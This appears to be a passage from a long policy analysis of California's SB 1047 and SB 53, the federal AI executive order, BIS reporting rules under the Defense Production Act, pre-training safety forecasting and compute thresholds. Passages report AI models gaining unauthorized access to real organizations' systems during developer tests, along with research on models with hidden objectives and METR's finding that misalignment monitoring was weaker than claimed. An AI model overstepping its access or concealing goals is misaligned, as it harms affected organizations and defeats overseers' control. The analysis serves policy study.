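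That bill met much less resistance in 2025. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reported that Silicon Valley did not seem to be "at war with it" and that Anthropic had endorsed it outright. Newsom signed it that September. The new bill relied mainly on disclosure and did not require a shutdown capability before training, so the weaker opposition does not show that critics had come to accept SB 1047. It suggests that much of the industry had objected more to liability and prescribed precautions than to telling the public about its safety practices.

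### What evidence would change minds

If critics accept only a mass-casualty attack as evidence, they can't be persuaded in time to prevent that attack. Newsom himself rejected that standard. In a 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning that a sudden leap in capabilities could "make mitigation impossible" for those who had waited.

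Less drastic evidence should move critics like Lofgren. Controlled trials could show that a model helps novices build a weapon much more than an internet search does. Investigators could find that thieves had used stolen weights in an attack, or that a model had caused serious damage during training despite ordinary computer security. Tests that reliably predicted such harm would address Meta's complaint about missing standards. Developers hold much of this evidence, so people who want policy to follow evidence have a reason to support early reporting, even if they oppose early precautions.

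Supporters of duties that begin before training should moderate their position if evidence shows that these duties add less than they expected. The duties would add less if controls on laboratory materials stopped attackers who had capable models, or if better isolation of tests ended incidents like those of 2026. They would also add less if most serious harm came from small models or from changes that users made after release.

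Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz both cited Meta's decision to withhold a model from Europe because of European regulations as evidence of the burdens of regulation, but Andreessen Horowitz's other example, Apple, concerned a European competition law. A better test would be whether developers stop publishing weights after a safety law like SB 1047 takes effect and cite it as their reason. If they withheld only models that had failed serious tests and published those that had passed, the law would be working as its supporters intended. If they withheld harmless models because their lawyers could not rule out a lawsuit, Li and Ng would have been right about the harm.

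## The case that the president and California lacked the authority

Some opponents of the two measures objected less to the duties than to who was imposing them. They argued that Congress had never authorized the president to make AI developers report on safety, and that California should have left the subject to Congress. The lack of a federal statute affects the two arguments differently, because a president generally needs a statute to impose duties on private companies, while a state can act to protect its residents unless federal law or the Constitution prevents it.

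### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act deals mostly with supply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the president make companies put certain federal contracts ahead of other orders, and Title III lets him subsidize goods that national defense requires. The executive order relied on section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555), a less prominent power among the general provisions in Title VII.

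Section 705(a) authorizes the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence clarifying that the power covers "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. Commerce had been surveying industries since the 1980s, so it seems the sentence confirmed an existing practice. The same law extended the Act's definition of "national defense" to the protection of critical infrastructure.

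According to *Investigations; Records; Reports; Subpoenas; Right to Counsel*, PolicyRisk's summary of the section, officials using this power must clearly define the purpose of an investigation and must not demand information if a responsible agency already has adequate data.

BIS's proposed rule applied this power to AI developers because of military suppliers' expected needs. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable, and makers of satellites and radar used it to filter out noise. BIS argued that if these manufacturers came to depend on large general-purpose models, the government would have to ensure that the models were available, reliable and secure.

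The argument is strongest for availability, because counting the companies that train large models and the clusters they could use is close to what BIS does for any industry. It is weaker for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the results have little bearing on whether a tank manufacturer can use the model. BIS answered that it needed these results to decide whether to invest in countermeasures, or in safeguards against theft and misuse by adversaries. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security, so the connection is reasonable, though less direct.

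### Whether reporting was regulation by another name

Mehra (2025) set out the case against this reading in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Industry groups and Republican legislators made similar arguments.

Mehra accepts that section 705 is worded broadly. But the president can use it only to enforce or administer the Act, so its reach depends on the Act's purpose. In Mehra's view, that purpose is to keep essential goods available for national defense. President Truman used the Act to expand industry during the Korean War, and Presidents Trump and Biden used it to speed up vaccine production during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, since the market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year or so after Biden's order. Mehra concludes that the reports seemed designed to inform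 future regulation, and that the president was using an emergency supply law to get around Congress.

This suspicion had some basis. When reporting began, the White House's AI adviser said that companies needed to meet a safety "bar", although section 4.2 did not set one. Egan, Simon and colleagues wrote in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, a note by the law firm Skadden, that the reported information could inform future export controls on AI models.

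However, the absence of a shortage is a poor argument against an industry study, because governments study industries partly to find out whether a shortage is coming. Mehra also attributes to the reporting duty some aims that came from the order's opening sections and had little to do with it, such as labeling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination. The tests listed in section 4.2 concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that could replicate themselves, which are much closer to national defense.

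Mehra would still leave a future president considerable power. In Mehra's view, an order would be lawful if it had a concrete connection with defense capabilities, focused on specific threats and imposed measures tied to tangible defense needs. One of Mehra's examples is requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. That would demand more of developers than a quarterly report. Section 705 covers only information, so it could not authorize this requirement alone, and no president could have used it to require a safety protocol or a shutdown capability like SB 1047's.

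The better objection is that a study normally ends, but BIS wanted an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry. Egan and colleagues distinguish BIS's existing authority to run surveys from the continuing reports that the rule would have added. Still, Congress allowed the president to require reports "by regulation", and the sentence granting that power does not limit him to a single request.

### How a court might have ruled

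No court appears to have ruled on the reporting duty. Mehra discussed how judges might approach it but cited no decision on the order, and Trump revoked the order the same month.

A challenger would probably have invoked the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under this doctrine, courts hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a decision of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. Mehra concedes that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, but thinks they might extend it to executive orders. BIS's rule would have been an agency regulation, so it would have been easier to challenge on this ground than the order itself.

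The economic half of this argument looks weak. Mehra had no figure for the cost of compliance. Even at $1,000 an hour, the 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected would come to $5 million, a twentieth of what a developer had to spend on computing power before SB 1047 covered a model. Mehra also counts delays in deploying products as a cost, but the proposed rule did not make companies wait for anything. The political half is stronger. Mehra notes that legislators in 45 states introduced 694 bills on AI in 2024, which suggests that the public and its representatives considered the subject important and unsettled.

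Mehra also relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton issued under a procurement law. Mehra reads the case as requiring a clear "nexus" between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The case gives only limited guidance, because the court struck down Clinton's order for conflicting with federal labor law. But the need for a nexus may explain why BIS wrote so much about tanks and satellites in a rule that most people understood to be about AI safety.

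A court would probably have upheld the one-time survey, which closely resembled what Commerce had done for decades. It would probably also have upheld quarterly questions about planned training runs, clusters and security. The rule's open-ended fourth subject was more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because BIS could have used it to ask about matters unrelated to defense.

### Secrets, frequency and the definition of training

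The proposed rule also drew practical objections. BIS would normally have responded to comments in a final rule, but it never issued one, so its answers are the ones it gave in the proposal.

One objection was that a central store of company secrets would attract spies. BIS would have known where the largest clusters were, who possessed the model weights and how each company protected them, though it would not have held the weights itself. A foreign intelligence service could have used this information to choose the easiest target. BIS's main answer was that the DPA required it to keep the information confidential, but a rule against officials publishing a company's answers does not stop an intruder from stealing them. BIS's request for advice on storage suggests that it had not decided how to store the information. This seems the most serious practical objection, and the remedy is to improve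 storage or ask for shorter answers rather than to drop the reports.

Critics also thought quarterly notices were too frequent. BIS replied that the schedule balanced the government's need for timely information against the burden on companies, which could plan around fixed dates. Companies that had answered the 2024 survey would not have had to repeat their answers. Less frequent notices would have let more training runs start and finish unreported.

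The third complaint was that BIS defined training too broadly. The definition was broad enough to cover a student's homework, but BIS noted that the compute threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

The critics had a better point about which models the rule covered. BIS wrote that it intended the rule for dual-use foundation models, but the operative text required notice of "any AI model training run" above the threshold. A company that used that much computing power to train a weather model would have had to notify BIS, even if the model could do nothing dangerous. BIS could have fixed this by adding a few words to the final rule.

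### Whether California should have left the matter to Congress

OpenAI made the parallel objection to SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter to Senator Wiener, arguing that the federal government should handle AI's national security risks and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. There is a good case for this, since federal agencies employ weapons scientists and hold classified information about what attackers are trying to do, while California's attorney general has little of either. Developers also tend to train one model for the whole country, so a strict law in one state can in effect set the rules for the others.

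Wiener replied that he would have preferred a federal law, but that Congress had not passed one. Congress had indeed done little to restrict AI, according to Mehra's brief. Its members had introduced more than 120 bills related to AI, and the few that became law were mostly parts of larger packages that promoted research instead of restricting it. If Mehra's objection to the order and OpenAI's objection to the bill are both right, developers would have had no such duties until Congress acted. Some critics would have been content with that, but it is a serious drawback if the risks are as near as the bill's supporters believed.

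OpenAI's argument was also mainly about which government should act, and it did not show that California lacked the power to act. States regulate many dangerous activities that also concern the federal government. Congress can override state AI laws, as some current bills would, but it had not done so when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

The Constitution also limits how far a state can regulate business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A developer that offered its model to Californians would have been in a similar position to those farmers, but the case would have helped the state much less against a company that trained and used a model elsewhere and sold nothing in California. A state may therefore find a duty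 that begins before release harder to defend than one that begins with a sale. This was not a pressing problem in 2024, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had their headquarters in California.

### Whether a president could send the survey again

As of 5 December 2026, the Defense Production Act is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025 and has since passed only short extensions. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records that a defense law moved the expiry date from 30 January to September 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding act then moved it from 30 September to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed that act in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

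Congress also has to agree on government funding by 11 December and had not done so by 25 November, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A new funding law would extend the DPA only if Congress included a provision to do so. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April, would extend the DPA for longer, to 30 September 2031. The bill would put new conditions on the president's power to give federal contracts priority. It would leave the power to collect information largely intact, but would ban using it to obtain sensitive personal information.

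If the DPA lapses, the president might keep the power to demand reports until December 2028, because section 705(a) grants it while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the expiry clause, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Termination of chapter*, exempts several sections by number, and section 705 is not among them. A company could therefore argue that the power ends with the rest of the Act. The government would have the better argument, since the company's reading would give the words about two more years no effect.

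A president could probably send AI developers a new survey, and might not need a new executive order to do it. BIS had traced its authority to the 2012 Executive Order 13603, which delegated DPA powers to Commerce and other departments. Trump's revocation of Biden's order left that one in place. BIS still runs such surveys. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. Requiring quarterly reports would take longer because BIS would have to propose a new rule. Companies could also object if another agency already held adequate data.

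The current administration has been willing to use the DPA elsewhere. Trump invoked it in October 2026 to increase oil production, as Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention. But the oil order does little to settle the argument about AI, because Congress expressly included energy production in the Act's definition of national defense.

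A company that ignored a new survey would risk a fine of at most $10,000, which the DPA Modernization Act would raise to $100,000. Both amounts are trivial compared with the cost of a large training run, but the existing law also allows up to a year in prison for willful refusal.

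## Can a developer vouch for a model before training it?

A law that applies before training must require something developers can honestly provide before there is a model to test. SB 1047's critics doubted that anyone could know in advance how dangerous a model would be, while its supporters thought developers could at least prepare for the possibility that it would be dangerous. Between April and August 2024, the bill's drafters moved much closer to the critics' view.

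### From excluding danger to taking care

The California Legislature's draft of 8 April required developers to determine, before training a covered model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". They could make one only if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was roughly the ability to enable what the final bill called a critical harm. Developers also had to allow for a safety margin and later modifications. Those who certified all this under penalty of perjury were exempt from most of the other duties, including the protocol and the shutdown capability.

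One way to qualify under the draft was to show that the planned model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe, and would have no greater general capability. This might have suited a company repeating what others had done, but not one building the most capable model yet. That company would have had to train under the full set of duties, including one that came closer to prohibiting a training run than anything in the final bill. It could not start training if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm.

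On 16 April the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so developers no longer had to consider whether they qualified. Its 5 June draft then lowered the standard, requiring a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The draft added that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

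The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that developers had to train a model to find out whether it qualified, but could not train it until they knew. This was partly wrong, because developers could still train under the full duties if they did not claim the exemption. But the Chamber was right that nobody could test a model for the exemption before the model existed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the Chamber's objection in its June analysis and also found this confusing. It added that exempting some models made little sense when the bill treated every model above the compute threshold as inherently risky. The committee's amendments removed both the exemption and the duty not to start a risky run.

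After June, the developer had to give "reasonable assurance" in its protocol that it would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explains that they did so because models can behave in unexpected ways and developers could not foresee every harm.

### What the standards meant in law

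The negligence standard of reasonable care judges conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation, given what they knew or should have found out. A common formula for this, which lawyers trace to the American judge Learned Hand, treats leaving out a precaution as negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the possible loss, and P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss. If $1 million of extra testing would make a $500 million disaster one percentage point less likely, it would prevent an expected loss of $5 million, so a reasonable company would pay for it. The formula is hard to apply to an untrained model because nobody has a good estimate of P.

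Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's final text gave courts more specific guidance. It listed four considerations as relevant but not conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's protocol
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigor of the developer's work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks of critical harm

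None of these asks whether the developer's prediction turned out to be right.

The effect of the changes is easier to see on one set of facts. Suppose a company is planning a $200 million run. Its smaller models cannot help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the trend suggests that the new model will not be able to either. The company follows its protocol and tests the model during training, but the finished model turns out to give expert help. In a lawsuit the attorney general, as the plaintiff, would normally have had to prove a violation, but the company would have needed different evidence to defend itself under each version:

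| Version | What the company had to be able to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April, positive safety determination | Before training, it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | The trend would probably not have been enough |
| 5 June, limited duty exemption | Before training, it had "reasonable assurance" that there would be no such capability | The trend might have been enough |
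| Late June and July, protocol | Following the protocol gave "reasonable assurance" against producing a model with an unreasonable risk | The surprise would have counted against the company, unless its safeguards kept the risk reasonable |
| August, protocol and general duty | It took "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model | The company could have relied on its forecasts, tests and response, even though the forecast was wrong |

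The early drafts were more forgiving than they look in the table, and even the strictest excused some honest mistakes. A company that wrongly claimed the determination or exemption in good faith would still have complied with that provision if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. The August version protected the company more broadly, but before using or releasing the model, the company would still have had to deal with the danger it had found.

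### What Anthropic asked for

The best-documented request for these changes came from Anthropic, which the bill would probably have covered. In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators adopted a list of amendments. It objected mainly to letting the state sue over the content of a company's safety plan before any harm had occurred, because it thought the science was not developed enough. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months refining the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

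In its letter, Anthropic proposed that companies should have to publish a protocol but be free to decide its contents. If a poor protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the company should share liability. Anthropic also responded to Andrew Ng's comparison between a model and an electric motor. It agreed that courts should not hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist's plans, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent them. But it argued that developers can train a model to refuse, so they have a duty to investigate how people might misuse it.

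The August text included many of Anthropic's requests. Legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency that would have issued safety guidance and reviewed companies' certifications. They made the quality of a protocol relevant to reasonable care, as Anthropic had suggested, although it had wanted this to apply only after a catastrophe. They also added the limit on civil penalties before any harm occurs. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the duties on cloud providers, which it had wanted to remove.

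Legislators weakened the bill's penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Under the proposal in Anthropic's letter, the state could have acted against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, even before any harm. Under the final text, the attorney general could have sought a court order against such a company at that stage, but not a civil penalty. Anthropic's proposal gave companies more freedom over what they promised, but it would have been better at making them promise something before training.

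In a second letter, to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain. It still worried that the attorney general could seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to judge compliance with open-ended terms such as "reasonable care". When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year, it wrote more harshly of the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". That description fits the spring drafts better than the version Newsom vetoed, which left the protocol's details to each company.

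### When internal use entered the bill

While legislators reduced what a developer had to promise before training, they added to what it had to do before using the finished model internally. In the April draft, the later duties applied before "commercial, public, or widespread use", which would not have covered most use by a company's own staff. The earliest version that clearly covered such use is the text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, which required an assessment and safeguards "before using a covered model", regardless of who was using it.

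The June wording had two problems. It had no exception for testing, so read literally, it required a developer to assess a model before using it, even to run the assessment. Its ban on using dangerous models also still covered only commercial or public use. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in its summary of the July version that the ban did not mention private use, and concluded that its effect on companies with in-house models was unclear.

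By 22 August the California Legislature had extended the ban to every use except training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance, and the final bill made the same exceptions for the assessment. These changes fixed both problems and postponed the most demanding safety judgment until the developer would have a model to examine.

### How well developers can forecast a model

Developers can predict some properties of a model very accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth. If a dollar bought 10^18 operations, a run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million and a model trained with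 a thousandth of that compute would cost $100,000. Even a forecast that took several small models would therefore cost far less than the full run.

Predicting a particular ability is harder. OpenAI left the 15 hardest programming problems out of its forecast. It also described a reasoning task on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on how performance on specific tasks changes with scale and found predictable trends only 39% of the time. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

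Dangerous abilities are probably among the harder ones to forecast, because small models usually fail at them completely. If several small models each fail all of 100 attempts, each model's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and their results show no upward trend that could be used to predict how a larger model will perform.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training adds more uncertainty, although researchers have made progress in predicting its results. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fitted curves to the early part of large training runs and predicted fairly well how the runs would end. But it predicted scores on problems like those the model was training on, and it needed results from the run itself. The method is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than for vouching for a model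 beforehand.

A developer also had to consider what other people might do to its model. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). According to leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many. Such changes are not necessarily dangerous, but a developer could not learn from an accurate forecast of the original model what someone could do to it with a tiny amount of further training.

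Forecasts about the whole field may be more reliable than forecasts about one model. In August 2024 Anthropic expected that AI could enable serious misuse in areas such as cyberattacks and biology in as little as one to three years. The companies' August 2026 open letter about AI-assisted cyberattacks fits that forecast. Anthropic signed the letter, so it was partly confirming its own prediction, but the forecast's general direction seems right. Such a forecast can justify preparing for dangerous models without showing which training run will produce the first one.

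### How far to trust tests on a finished model

Waiting until a model is trained does not fully solve the problem, because developers have struggled to rule out dangers even then. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for this one, so it added stronger safeguards. A company that could not rule out the danger after training could hardly have made a "positive safety determination" before training.

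Tests for bad intentions are less mature than tests for dangerous knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data, and most outside testers lack that access too.

In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's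 methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic, like the spring draft's test, depends on what a model cannot do, so it gets weaker as models improve. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic suggested that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had better-established practices. Two years have now passed, and METR's review suggests that the practices are not yet good enough to support a standard like "reasonably exclude".

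### Promising to test and stop

A developer can promise to test a model without knowing what it will be able to do. It could commit to testing the model after 10^25 operations, after 3 × 10^25 and at the end of training, and to pausing the run if the model helps novices with a weapons-related task much more than an internet search does. Clinical researchers do something similar when they set early-stopping rules for a trial before they know whether the drug works. The objection that nobody can predict a model's capabilities is therefore strong against the April draft but fairly weak against the August one.

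In July, Anthropic objected that a large training run can last several months, which made it impractical to describe every later test completely before the run began. It also feared that detailed rules could lock the industry into poor methods. The August amendments mostly met these objections by requiring a testing procedure before training and a record of the specific tests later. But a company could make its procedure so general that no result would ever oblige it to stop. A reasonable compromise would be to specify, before training, the dangers to test for, the testing schedule and the results that require a pause, and to choose the test questions later.

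A developer that promises to test its model still needs some forecasts. Under the final text, its security had to match the model's risks before training began, so it could not wait for test results to decide how well to protect the weights. It had to estimate how dangerous the model might become, though under the reasonable care standard it could allow for uncertainty by choosing stronger security than its best guess required. Setting security levels is probably the most defensible use of a forecast in such a law.

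### What would settle the question

The disagreement about forecasting is unusually easy to test, because every large training run produces a model whose scores can be compared with predictions. Before each run, developers could give a regulator or an independent body their predicted scores on a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests, with a 90% confidence range for each score. After training, the same body could compare them with the results. If about 90% of the results fell within the ranges, and the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, a standard like "reasonable assurance" would start to look workable. If models often did much better than their developers had predicted, the law should rely on security and on promises to test and stop.

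The comparison would mean little if the tests missed dangerous abilities. Independent teams would also need to examine some of the same models, with more time and full access, and record how often they found something the developer had missed. Developers could start making the forecasts now at little extra cost, since they already train smaller models to plan their large runs. If a surprise could lead to a penalty, companies would have an incentive to predict high scores, so a regulator would get more honest forecasts by requiring companies to forecast without punishing good-faith errors.

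## Does a compute threshold pick out the right models?

Both measures used training compute to decide which models to cover, since a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. An inspector with access to the hardware records can also check the figure afterward. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities.

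The threshold of 10^26 operations mattered mostly because no developer had yet trained a model with that much compute, so it excluded the models of 2023 and applied only to the next, larger generation. The executive order used it first, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the high thresholds in later American bills as inspired by the order.

### Estimating a training run

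Developers commonly estimate training compute with the formula C = 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The essay *scaling laws as governance clocks* connects the formula with a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

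Only active parameters count because many recent models use just some of their weights for each token. A model with 3.2 trillion parameters that uses an eighth of them has 400 billion active ones. If its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. About 4% more data would put the model over the threshold without making it more dangerous, so a developer that wanted to avoid the duties could stop training slightly early and lose very little.

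The texts left some room for argument about what counts as an operation. The order, as printed in the Federal Register, defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving floating-point numbers, so on a literal reading even storing a number counted. BIS's rule counts a multiplication and addition as two operations, which matches the formula. SB 1047 had no such rule, and a developer that counted the pair as one could have reported 4.8 × 10^25 operations for the same run.

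Neither measure accounted for numerical precision. A chip can perform at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so two developers who used identical clusters for a month could report very different totals if one trained in 8-bit and the other in 16-bit.

The order's two main thresholds are reasonably consistent, because a cluster just large enough that its owner must report it could train a reportable model in about a month. At 40% utilization, a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

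### How the cost condition could drift

Whether a model met SB 1047's $100 million cost condition depended on the market price of computing. Suppose a developer uses chips with a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilization, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations per hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. The bill would cover the model if each chip-hour cost $2, for a total of about $139 million, but not if it cost $1.40, for a total of about $97 million.

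| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

These prices are illustrative. A chip that does more work for the same rent has the same effect as a lower price. SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, so a fall in prices during a run would not have changed whether the duties applied. A company that expected prices to fall soon could have avoided the duties by waiting to start training.

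The cost condition also limited what the state could do about the problem, because the Government Operations Agency could have updated only the number of operations. If the agency had decided that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous and lowered the threshold to match, the bill would still have exempted a run of that size, which costs about $69 million at $2 an hour. The agency could have narrowed the bill's coverage freely, but it could not have extended it to runs that cost $100 million or less.

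Legislators added SB 1047's cost condition to protect smaller companies, and it would have done that. But it would also have made the bill's coverage depend on how much a model cost to train, and equally dangerous models become less expensive to train over time.

### Models above and below the line

In a proposed rule from September 2024, available on AGORA, BIS wrote that virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold and cited a survey Epoch AI had published in April of that year.

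At first, forecasters mainly expected the threshold to cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) estimated that by the end of 2028 developers would have trained 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations, and 103 to 306 above 10^25, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Epoch AI warned, based on its own projections, that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time. BIS seems to have expected the same, since it wrote that its updates might limit how many more companies had to report.

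A compute threshold can also miss models that advance the frontier. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes Anthropic's statement that many models used "considerably less" and reports that company co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning.

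Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models being above the threshold. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guessed that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable were above it and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably were not. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 were among the models that gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during Anthropic's tests. If Nesov is right, SB 1047 would not have covered either of them, and Anthropic would not have had to report their training runs under BIS's rule.

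A threshold frozen at 10^26 would have weakened SB 1047 more than federal reporting. Once a company reported one run above the threshold, BIS would have asked about its dual-use foundation models in general, and could have asked about the smaller ones. SB 1047's duties applied to individual models. Anthropic could have written a protocol for Mythos and trained an Opus model below the threshold alongside it, with no duties for the Opus model except the protection for employees who reported an unreasonable risk.

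The threshold could realistically stay frozen. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, also uses 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that, among other changes made to reduce opposition, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the bill's definitions by regulation, so changing the number now takes another law.

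### Why the same compute goes further

Developers keep getting more capability from each operation, for example with better data, network designs and training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the improvement at about sixfold a year. If that rate had held since the order was issued in October 2023, a developer in October 2026 could have matched a 10^26-operation model from 2023 with about 5 × 10^23 operations. Even at threefold a year, it would have needed only about 4 × 10^24. Kaplan thinks such progress has contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.

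These calculations probably overstate what a small developer can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In one invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone with a few hundred chips would gain little from such a discovery at a leading company. This is a good reason to doubt that everybody will soon be able to train dangerous models. It is much less reassuring about a leading company that trains at half the threshold, because that company would still get nearly all of the improvement.

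The forecasters who wanted to raise the threshold and the people now worried about what it misses can both be right, because they want it to serve different purposes. A threshold meant to track only the few most advanced models should rise as training runs get larger. Kumar and Manning considered one that adjusts automatically to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and expected it to catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. But if regulators want to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they should lower the threshold as training gets more efficient, and the number of covered models will grow quickly.

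SB 1047's definition of critical harm and the executive order's examples of weapons and cyberattacks both describe a fixed level of danger, which calls for a compute threshold that falls over time. Yet neither text specified whether the officials updating the thresholds should raise or lower them.

### Which computation counts

The compute count also depends on which stages count as training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, by Lorica (2026), compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss (error in predicting text), but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A law that counted only pretraining would have treated them as nearly the same model.

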